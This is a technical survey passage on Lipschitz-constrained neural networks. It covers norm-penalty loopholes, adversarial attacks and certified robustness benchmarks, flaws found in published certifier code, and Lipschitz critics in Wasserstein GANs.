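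Scale can also move between layers. If $a > 0$, ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and therefore

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x) = (aW_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac1a W_1x\right).$$

If the two layers have Frobenius norms 8 and 2, weight decay penalises the sum of their squares, 68. Dividing the first layer by $a = 2$ and multiplying the second by it makes both norms 4 and lowers the sum to 32, but the network computes the same function. For a given product of norms, the penalty is lowest when all the layers have equal norms, and Liu and colleagues point out that this rebalancing weakens the penalty in deep networks. If one of 28 equal-norm layers doubles its norm and the increase is then spread evenly across all of them, the sum of squares rises by only 5%, while the product of the norms doubles.

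Any penalty that adds up layer norms has the same loophole, including the squared spectral norm penalty and norm decay. A hard limit on each layer's norm closes it, because the product of the norms can't exceed the product of the limits. Liu and colleagues instead penalise the product of squared norms, or its logarithm in deep networks, and add a term that favours sparse weights.

Their results suggest that shifting scales is a small part of the problem. On the wide residual network, accuracy under ten-step PGD at 0.03 rose from 2.03% with weight decay to 3.03% with the new penalty. With adversarial training, it rose from 41.01% to 44.15%. Adding Parseval-style weighted averages to the ordinarily trained network raised accuracy under the same attack to 12.40%, but clean accuracy fell to 89.06%.

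Batch normalisation creates a larger loophole, which even a hard limit on the weights doesn't close. Dividing a convolution's weights by 10 also divides each output channel's standard deviation by 10, so the normalised output stays almost the same. ResNet, SENet and RegNet normally contain batch normalisation, so the norm of a convolution's weights is a poor guide to how much the convolution and its normalisation together amplify a change. Both of Liang and Huang's findings are therefore weaker evidence about Lipschitz constants, but they remain good evidence that penalising weight norms in standard architectures is a poor defence. Farnia and colleagues left out batch normalisation when they tested spectral limits, which may be one reason for their better results.

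### Sensitivity near the data

Even the true Lipschitz constant can be a poor guide to robustness, because it depends on the steepest part of the function, even if that part is far from any data. Suppose a score is −1 for inputs below −0.01, 1 for inputs above 0.01, and rises in a straight line between them. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, but if all the data lie at least 0.5 from zero, every prediction is stable within a distance of 0.49. A certificate based on the global constant would guarantee only 0.01. Liang and Huang prove more generally that if the classes are far enough apart, a neural network can classify every attacked input correctly and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

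This shows that a large Lipschitz constant need not be harmful, but a small one could still help. Liang and Huang also argue that a global limit reduces accuracy, because a 1-Lipschitz function cannot fit $1/x$ between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in magnitude. But that is a regression problem, and a classifier could meet the limit by rescaling its scores.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, connect the local view with adversarial training. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the class scores at image $x$. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space. As long as the perturbation stays inside one region, the scores change by $J(x)\delta$, so

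$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_q = \epsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p\to q}.$$

The norm on the right is the largest ratio of score change, in the $\ell_q$ norm, to input change, in the $\ell_p$ norm. An attack that maximises the change in scores therefore computes a matrix norm, and training against this attack penalises that norm at each training image.

Roth and colleagues prove that, as the step size goes to infinity, the steps of PGD become those of power iteration on $J(x)$. Their theorem requires the attack to maximise the $\ell_q$ distance between clean and perturbed scores, whereas most adversarial training uses cross-entropy. It also assumes that all permitted perturbations keep the input in one linear region. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks remained close to linear up to the perturbation size used in training, so the equivalence held approximately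 within that range.

They then compared four ways of training on CIFAR-10: ordinary training, adversarial training, a penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, and a penalty on the spectral norm of $J(x)$ at the training images. They chose the penalty strengths so that clean accuracy matched that of adversarial training. Under a ten-step attack, the penalty on $J(x)$ gave the same robustness as adversarial training, while the penalty on weight matrices barely improved on ordinary training. Adversarial training and the penalty on $J(x)$ also greatly reduced the singular values of the derivatives, while the weight penalty hardly changed them.

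The weight penalty may have failed partly because the networks' batch normalisation cancelled it. The success of the local penalty is more informative, since $J(x)$ includes the effect of every operation in the network. However, the local penalty needs about as much computation as adversarial training, and it provides no guarantee for new images, whereas a global limit also holds for them.

Roth and colleagues also argue that single-step attacks are weak because they amount to stopping power iteration after one round. This explanation applies to attacks that maximise the overall change in scores. Within a linear region, one step along the gradient of a single margin is the best possible attack on that margin, so curvature seems the likelier reason when single-step attacks miss nearly every adversarial example.

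### What an attack can establish

A successful attack proves that the network fails on that input, so Liang and Huang's near-zero accuracies at 4/255 are conclusive for the networks they tested. The improvements that Cisse, Farnia, Roth and their colleagues measured are provisional, because a better attack could succeed where theirs failed and make the improvements smaller.

Sometimes an attack fails because the network's gradients give it little useful information, for instance when the loss is nearly flat around each image. This is called gradient masking. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts how it inflated the reported robustness of many defences until Athalye and colleagues broke them in 2018. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist in which Carlini and colleagues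 ask researchers to adapt attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack, and check that each has converged.

AutoAttack automates much of this testing with four attacks. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions, a third searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that including a gradient-free attack makes it unlikely that hidden gradients inflate the results. The paper also tests four perturbation sizes, which shows whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses as perturbations grow.

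A single attack can overestimate robustness even when it runs for many steps. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, another adversarially trained network scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Farnia's 15-step and Roth's 10-step results could be several points too high for the same reason. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), two training set-ups seemed to improve robustness under a combination of single-step attacks and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant. The norm of the attack also matters. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), a Euclidean attack needed larger perturbations to fool a norm-constrained perceptron than an equally accurate unconstrained one, but this does not show how well the constrained network would resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

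AutoAttack is itself only a collection of known methods. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that networks which look robust under current tests may fail against attacks that nobody has developed yet. For a given norm and perturbation size, *LiST* (2026) sets out what the two kinds of test establish together:

$$\text{certified robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

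If a network has certificates for 40% of test images and classifies 60% correctly under attack, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. A better attack can lower the 60% figure, and a tighter Lipschitz bound can raise the 40% figure.

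## Experiments that measure certified accuracy

Certified robust accuracy holds against every attack within the stated radius if the proof is sound. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 rose from about 61% with Cayley layers in 2021 to almost 82% with LipNeXt in 2026. Larger networks, better losses and generated training images seem to explain most of the rise, and the choice of orthogonal layer explains little of it.

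The radius of 36/255 is small. A perturbation of that length could change one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.65 of a step each.

### Training for margin

A network with Lipschitz constant $L$ has a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ whenever its margin $M$ exceeds $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$. Most recent designs fix $L$ at 1 with the layer constructions described earlier. Others compute a bound on $L$ throughout training and include it in the loss, so that training can raise the margin or lower the constant. Lipschitz-margin training (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) is an example.

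The simplest loss for this purpose is the hinge loss $\max(0, \sqrt2 L\varepsilon - M)$, which falls to zero once an image is certified. Serrurier and colleagues point out that the target margin is hard to choose. Images beyond the target no longer influence training, but if it is so high that no image reaches it, the hinge loss becomes the Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss, which produces poor classifiers.

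Lipschitz-margin training uses a smoother loss. It subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, so a lead of exactly $m$ counts as a tie. Prach and Lampert later added a temperature $t$, and Brau and colleagues write the combined loss as

$$\ell(x,y) = t\cdot\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{F(x) - m\,e_y}{t}\right),\, y\right).$$

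Here $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and a typical offset is $m = \sqrt2 L\varepsilon$. This $t$ is the reciprocal of the $\tau$ used earlier for the six examples on a line.

The temperature determines which images influence training most. For example, with two classes, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 36/255$, $m$ is 0.20. An image with a margin of 0.5 is then certified, while one with a margin of −0.1 is misclassified. The gradients that increase their margins have sizes 0.43 and 0.57 when $t = 1$, and 0.002 and 0.998 when $t = 0.05$. A high temperature therefore keeps widening margins that are already sufficient, while a low one concentrates on images whose margins are too small. This fits Brau and colleagues' report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii and reduce clean accuracy.

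GloRo, by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, turns certification into an extra class. If $y$ is the top class, the network gets an additional "abstain" output with the score

$$F_\bot(x) = \max_{j\ne y}F_j(x) + \sqrt2 L\varepsilon,$$

and training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs. An image has a certificate exactly when the abstain class does not win. Suppose the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.7 and $L = 1$. At radius 36/255, the abstain score is 1.90 and the prediction stands. At 72/255 it is 2.10, so the network abstains.

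EMMA extends this idea by adjusting the offsets for each image according to its runner-up class, so training encourages a large radius against the closest competing class rather than equally against all classes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai et al., 2025) introduced logit annealing, which gives less weight to images whose margins are already well above the target. In a 1-Lipschitz network, steepening the scores around one image can limit the margins possible on others, so extra margin on safe images may be wasted.

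### The $\ell_2$ results

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, as collected in *LipNeXt*. Lai and colleagues built the BRONet network from block reflector (BRO) layers. Generated images are training images produced by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 21M | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
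| CPL XL | 236M | no | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL Large | 136M | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRO layers | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the LipNeXt paper reports results at two radii. Each radius has its own network, trained with a maximum radius of 1.5 times the test radius.

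| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Clean | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The figures in the LipNeXt rows come from its own developers. Brau and colleagues discuss the design in their later tutorial but do not retest it. The oldest baselines, SOC and Cayley networks, have had more scrutiny, because Meunier and colleagues retrained both before comparing their own layer with them.

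LipNeXt's advantage shrinks when the models are more closely matched. At about the same size and without generated images, LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.1 points lower than BRONet's, and its certified accuracy is 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 points higher at the three radii. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt leads an 86-million-parameter BRONet by 3.6 points at radius 36/255, but by only 0.5 points if BRONet trains with generated images. LipNeXt's 8-point gain at radius 1 is over a LiResNet with about a fortieth as many parameters.

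Researchers have also tried newer layers outside image classification. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole residual block with several inner layers. They claim accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL layers on 121 small tabular datasets.

### How LipNeXt scales

LipNeXt avoids two expensive steps in earlier networks, computing orthogonal matrices from free parameters and making convolutions orthogonal. Each block transforms its input $X$ into

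$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(X + p)) + b\big).$$

Here $p$ is a learned position signal, $R$ and $M$ are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, and $b$ is a bias. The shift $S$ moves a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. The activation $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and passes the rest unchanged. At the end, the network takes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions. None of these steps can increase the norm of a change in the input.

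A theorem supports replacing convolutions with shifts, though the replacement looks crude. With circular padding, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

The published proof that only shifts preserve distances exactly has a gap. It relies on the kernel's entries summing to $\pm1$ and their squares summing to 1, but the kernel $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$ also meets both conditions, and it preserves distances on a circular signal of three values. The theorem does hold if the image is large enough compared with the kernel. A kernel that preserves distances must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had more than one non-zero entry, some shift would leave only its first non-zero entry overlapping the copy's last one. The product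 of those two entries would then have to be zero, which is impossible. This result applies to convolutions that act on one channel at a time, and convolutions that mix channels have more freedom.

Removing the shifts lowered the clean accuracy of the 256-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel instead gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network lost information about where features had been.

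The optimiser updates $R$ and $M$ by multiplying them by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix $A$. Large networks use small learning rates, so a few terms of the exponential series are enough. The algorithm stops after $A^2$ if the Frobenius norm of $A$ is below 0.05, adds one or two more terms for larger steps, and computes the full exponential only when the norm reaches 1. In exact arithmetic, the shortest version lengthens a vector by at most about 2 parts in 10 million. These errors accumulate, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

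These savings make very large networks practical. On a machine with eight H100 processors, the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained LipNeXt networks of different sizes on 400 ImageNet classes to study scaling, and certified them at radius 1. With 32 blocks, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The wider network has 16 times as many parameters, so certified accuracy rose by an average of about 1.8 points each time the parameter count doubled, with no sign of levelling off in that range.

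Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy was 24.7% with 16 blocks, 26.2% with 32, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. With the parameter count fixed at one billion, 32 blocks gave the best result.

### Where the accuracy goes

The earlier section on attacks described an unconstrained wide residual network that classified 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 79.7% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. Without generated images, LipNeXt reaches 85.0% and 57.4%, which is 11 and 22 points lower. With them, it reaches 92.7% and 63.6%, narrowing the gaps to 3 and 16 points. On ImageNet, a standard unconstrained ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, 19 points more than the largest LipNeXt.

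These comparisons favor the constrained networks, because the unconstrained ones are much smaller and older and did not use generated data. The loss of accuracy is therefore real, and it is larger on tasks with many classes, but the norm constraint may not cause all of it.

The LipNeXt paper also lists results from Lai and colleagues for seven ways of bounding the layers, all trained with generated images and using between 59 and 83 million parameters. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges only from 85.4% to 87.2%, and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley layer scores 86.7% and 77.7%, compared with 74.6% and 61.4% for the original Cayley network. Because both networks use the same kind of layer, these gains of 12 and 16 points came from a larger and newer architecture, a different loss and more data.

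Prach, Brau and colleagues compared layers under equal training-time budgets in 2024. Brau and colleagues report that, in this comparison, the residual terms in CPL and SLL layers improved performance. The advantage is hard to see in the later results, where SLL layers score 85.6% and 76.8%, near the bottom of the range. Brau and colleagues decline to name a best layer because the choice depends on memory, computing time, architecture and the radius to be certified.

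**Network size.** In 2023, Prach and Lampert observed that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it. Larger networks should help with that problem. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters improved its clean and certified accuracy at every radius on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 3.5 points, but certified accuracy fell by 0.4 points at 72/255 and by 2.6 at 108/255. The LipNeXt paper attributes the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network learns margins on its training images that do not carry over to new ones. At that size, the amount of data has become the main limitation.

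**Data.** With BRO layers and 68 million parameters, adding generated images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.6 points and certified accuracy by 7.7, 10.2 and 12.0 points at the three radii. The gain was largest at the largest radius, which requires the largest margins. Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data more systematically in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) and found that certified robust accuracy grows logarithmically with the size of the training set. Doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%. At that rate, gaining 10 points takes four times as much data, and gaining 20 points takes 16 times as much.

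In the CIFAR-10 table, CPL XL and AOL Large have almost the same certified accuracy at 36/255, but AOL Large has 7 points less clean accuracy and 16 points more certified accuracy at 108/255. Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced the AOL layer in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* and designed their loss, which includes a temperature, to favour larger radii. The two networks also use different layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. However, different layers give similar results when trained the same way, which suggests that the loss matters more.

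On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for radius 1. Both networks have the same architecture and satisfy the same 1-Lipschitz constraint, so the 16-point difference comes from the training settings, chiefly the size of the required margin.

The clean accuracy of a certified network thus reflects both the limit on its Lipschitz constant and the requirement for large margins. Separating these effects would require training the same constrained architecture with almost no margin requirement and comparing it with an unconstrained network of equal size on the same data. The published benchmarks do not include this comparison because their networks are trained for certified accuracy. They do show that the loss of clean accuracy was much smaller in 2026 than the 2021 results suggested.

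### Certified accuracy in the $\ell_\infty$ norm

The results so far provide almost no evidence of robustness to attackers who can change every pixel slightly. An $\ell_2$ certificate of 36/255 covers a change of only 0.65 brightness steps in every coordinate, while the usual $\ell_\infty$ benchmark on CIFAR-10 allows 8 steps. Networks with $\ell_\infty$ constraints are more suitable for these attacks, and the best of them use the distance and sorting units described in the section on expressiveness.

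Zhang, Jiang and colleagues first reported a certified accuracy of 33.30% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, using $\ell_\infty$-distance networks. They raised this to 40.06% with the same architecture by replacing the hinge loss with a combination of scaled cross-entropy and a clipped hinge loss. Their later SortNet, which has a more general architecture, reaches 40.39% and classifies 54.84% of clean images correctly. The change of loss accounts for almost all of the improvement from 33.30% to 40.39%, so the first result overstated how much the norm constraint reduces accuracy.

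Even so, a clean accuracy of 55% is far below the 85% that LipNeXt reaches with $\ell_2$ constraints and no generated data. Part of the difference comes from the larger perturbations allowed, because a change of 8/255 in every coordinate has an $\ell_2$ norm about 12 times the smallest $\ell_2$ radius in the benchmarks. The stricter limits on each row's weights may also contribute.

Some of the loss could also be unavoidable for any classifier. If the same image could belong to either of two classes, even the best classifier makes some errors. Requiring a stable prediction within a radius adds more errors, because the classifier must then give an image near the overlap the same label as neighbours that belong to the other class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives from this an upper limit on certified accuracy for a given data distribution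 and $\ell_\infty$ radius. In one small experiment, a network with certified training reached 84.24%, about 1.5 points below the limit. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the estimated limit was also above the certified accuracy of the best method tested.

The limit probably explains little of the gap on CIFAR-10. In the measurements by Huster and colleagues described earlier, images of different classes almost always differed by about 100 brightness steps or more in some coordinate. A finite sample of images can't rule out an overlap between the underlying classes, but these distances give no sign of a conflict at 8 steps.

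Adversarial training does much better at the same radius when accuracy is measured with attacks. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. That network has no certificate, so its true robust accuracy could be lower than 74%, while SortNet's could be higher than its certified 40.39%. The 34-point difference comes partly from robustness and partly from comparing accuracy under attack with certified accuracy, and we can't tell from these two figures how much each contributes.

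Adversarial training is also approaching a limit. The scaling law behind the 74% result predicts a plateau at about 90%, and reaching it would take on the order of $10^{30}$ floating-point operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network used.

### Randomised smoothing at the same radius

Randomised smoothing certifies a network without constraining its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two most common classes under this noise, and let $\Psi^{-1}$ convert a probability to the matching point of the standard normal distribution. The certified $\ell_2$ radius is

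$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 1.16. Brau and colleagues explain that this is also a Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over the noise makes $\Psi^{-1}$ of each class probability $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz, however steep the original network is.

The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the certificate can be wrong. According to the LipNeXt paper, studies usually keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%, which takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image. Most studies therefore test no more than 1,000 images. A Lipschitz network needs one evaluation per image and has no sampling error.

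The LipNeXt paper includes results at radius 1 because that radius is common in work on smoothing, but it lists no smoothing results. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in 2019 that a smoothed ResNet-50 certified 37% of ImageNet test images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The smoothing result comes from 500 test images, so its margin of error is about 4 points, much smaller than the difference. On this benchmark, the most accurate deterministic certificates of 2026 were still well behind the probabilistic ones of 2019, although the smoothed network had only about an eightieth of the parameters.

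Smoothing therefore gives higher certified accuracy at large radii, while Lipschitz networks give certificates faster and with certainty. Speed matters most when every pixel needs its own prediction. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained Lipschitz networks to label each pixel of a street scene with its class, such as road or pedestrian. Each correctly labelled pixel has a certified radius computed from its margin. To find how many of these labels an attack of length $\varepsilon$ could change, they add up the squared radii from smallest to largest, stopping before the sum exceeds $\varepsilon^2$.

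Suppose four correctly labelled pixels have radii 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and an attack has length $\varepsilon = 0.3$, so $\varepsilon^2 = 0.09$. The squares of the two smallest radii add up to 0.05, and those of the three smallest add up to 0.14. The attack can therefore change at most two labels, and at least half of the pixels stay correct. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an attacker can change the scores of each pixel separately.

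Massena and colleagues certify a $1024\times1024$ image in less than 0.1 seconds. They report that this is about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, with comparable certificates.

### Auditing the certificates

All certified accuracies for Lipschitz networks depend on the Lipschitz constant being a true upper bound. Power iteration does not guarantee this, because it underestimates the spectral norm. It can also fail altogether if its starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that the matrix stretches most.

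Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, traced the exploitable errors mentioned earlier to three flaws in GloRo's published code.

The first was a mistake in the rescaling step of power iteration, which produced constants that were far too small for layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. With ReLU these changes cancel, so the network computes the same function and is no more robust than before. GloRo's code reported 98.42% certified accuracy for this network at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the true figure was at most about 13%.

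The second flaw affected images whose scores are all equal. The code certified these predictions at any radius, although the slightest change to the image can alter them. Someone who knows the weights can find such images by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues did so for networks trained on three datasets. The third flaw was that rounding turned the computed constant into zero when the weights were extremely small, which made every radius look safe.

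Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. The certifier replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and it uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To keep the fractions manageable, it cuts them off after 16 decimal places at each step and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes the constants once per network and then certifies each prediction in about 8 milliseconds.

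For networks trained in the normal way, the sound calculation barely lowers the certified results. On handwritten digits at radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of predictions, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's own code. Attacks showed that at most about 97.5% could be stable, so the bound is nearly tight. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the certified robust accuracy was 79.54%, 0.03 points below GloRo's figure. On CIFAR-10 it was 35.95%, 0.22 points below. Underestimated norms are therefore unlikely to have inflated benchmark results reported in good faith by much. The danger is greater when the person supplying a network wants it to look robust.

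The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases and cannot yet check BRONet or LipNeXt. Its CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 57.7%, about 30 points below the most advanced certified networks of the time, and computing the network's constants took hours. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover some floating-point problems.

Other published certificates have had smaller problems. Boissin and colleagues found a missing factor in the Householder activation. Correcting for it would shrink a claimed radius of 36/255 to about 25/255 if a network used the faulty version once, and further if several layers used it. Serrurier and colleagues scale their convolutions by an average over the image, which they say is not a strict bound. For a $3\times3$ kernel on a $32\times32$ image, their factor is 2.94, while a guarantee requires 3. This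 2% difference per layer could compound to 23% over ten layers.

LipNeXt's risk comes from training with bfloat16 numbers, which keep only about eight significant bits, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.4%. That is thousands of times more than the error from truncating the exponential series. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the precision of the whole computation, not just of the final certificate. Computing upper bounds on the norms of the final matrices in higher precision would remove much of this doubt, but the certificate would also have to allow for rounding in the scores.

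## Experiments with generative adversarial networks

Limiting how fast a discriminator's output can change with its input makes adversarial training more reliable and often improves the generated images. Spectral normalisation became a popular way to do this because it takes little computation and works with a wide range of optimiser settings. But its success doesn't seem to depend on holding the Lipschitz constant to 1. A stricter version works less well without extra tuning, and some of the strongest recent models penalise the discriminator's gradient instead of limiting its layer norms.

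### A discriminator that is too accurate

A generator turns a short noise vector into an image, so its images lie on low-dimensional surfaces in the space of possible images. With 128 noise values, these surfaces have at most 128 dimensions, while the space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072. Real images probably also lie close to a low-dimensional surface. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that unless two such surfaces line up exactly, the perfect discriminator described earlier exists, with zero gradient at almost every real and generated image.

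A nearly perfect discriminator causes nearly the same problem. If its output and gradient together differ from the perfect ones by less than $\epsilon$, the gradient of the generator's original loss is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ measures how much the generated images change with the generator's weights. To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a standard convolutional GAN, froze its generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates. In one case, the gradient reaching the generator fell by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates.

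The alternative generator loss from 2014, $-\log D(G(z))$, only partly solves this problem. Let $f$ be the discriminator's score before the sigmoid converts it to a probability $D$. The original loss multiplies the gradient of $f$ by $D$, and the alternative multiplies it by $1 - D$. At a score of −10, $D$ is 0.000045 and $1 - D$ is 0.99995, so the alternative removes the flatness caused by the sigmoid.

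Using $-\log D$ also introduces a new difficulty, which is that small errors in the discriminator can change the generator's update greatly. The gradient of $-\log D$ is $-\nabla D/D$, and for a very accurate discriminator both $\nabla D$ and $D$ are close to zero on generated images. Arjovsky and Bottou model the errors in $\nabla D$ and $D$ as independent Gaussian noise and show that the updates then have infinite variance. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiment the gradients did grow quickly and become noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the images visibly worse.

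### Why a Wasserstein critic must be 1-Lipschitz

When the discriminator is optimal, the original GAN loss measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which depends on how much two distributions overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example with two parallel line segments. If the real data lie on one segment and the generated data on another at distance $\theta$, the divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ except zero, so moving the segments closer doesn't reduce the loss until they coincide.

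The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that one has to move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. For the two segments it is $|\theta|$, which has a useful gradient everywhere except at zero. Searching over all ways of moving the mass is impractical for images, but the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula gives the same distance as a maximum over functions:

$$W = \max_{\mathrm{Lip}_2(f) \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[f(G(z))].$$

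One half of this formula is easy to prove. If a plan moves mass from each real image $x$ to a generated image $y$, and $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, then $f(x) - f(y) \le \|x - y\|_2$, so the difference in average scores can't exceed the plan's average distance. Every 1-Lipschitz critic therefore gives a lower bound on $W$, and by the duality theorem the best one reaches it. Without the Lipschitz limit, multiplying $f$ by 10 would multiply the difference by 10, and there would be no maximum. A limit of $K$ instead of 1 gives $KW$, which changes the scale of the generator's gradient but not its direction.

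A better critic also gives a more reliable gradient, so Arjovsky and colleagues could train it close to its optimum. In their experiment with two Gaussian distributions, a Wasserstein critic kept a usable gradient everywhere, while an ordinary discriminator's gradient vanished.

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani et al., 2017) proves that an optimal critic has slope 1 along the straight lines that join matched real and generated samples. But a plain ReLU network whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1 can have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear (see the section on expressiveness). A critic constrained this way will therefore tend to underestimate the Wasserstein distance when the optimal critic is nonlinear.

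### Clipping, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation

The original Wasserstein GAN enforces a Lipschitz constraint on the critic by clipping its weights. After each update, it sets any weight outside [−0.01, 0.01] to the nearest endpoint. This guarantees that the critic is Lipschitz, but the constant depends on the architecture. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint, but used it because it was simple and already worked fairly well.

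Weight clipping still allows a layer's amplification to vary widely. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and every weight has magnitude 0.01, the clipping limit. If all the weights have the same sign, the spectral norm is 5.12. If the signs are random, the layer multiplies the length of a typical vector by only about 0.23. Over ten such layers, ignoring activations, the first case can amplify a signal about 12 million times, while the second shrinks it to less than a millionth. The larger amplification requires matrices of rank one, so clipping favours the same loss of features that Miyato and colleagues criticise in weight normalisation.

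Gulrajani and colleagues observed both problems. In a 12-layer critic, gradients grew or decayed exponentially from layer to layer at clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. On toy datasets, clipped critics learned overly simple functions, and training pushed most weights to the two ends of the permitted interval. Weight normalisation, weight decay and limits on the 2-norm of the weights had similar problems.

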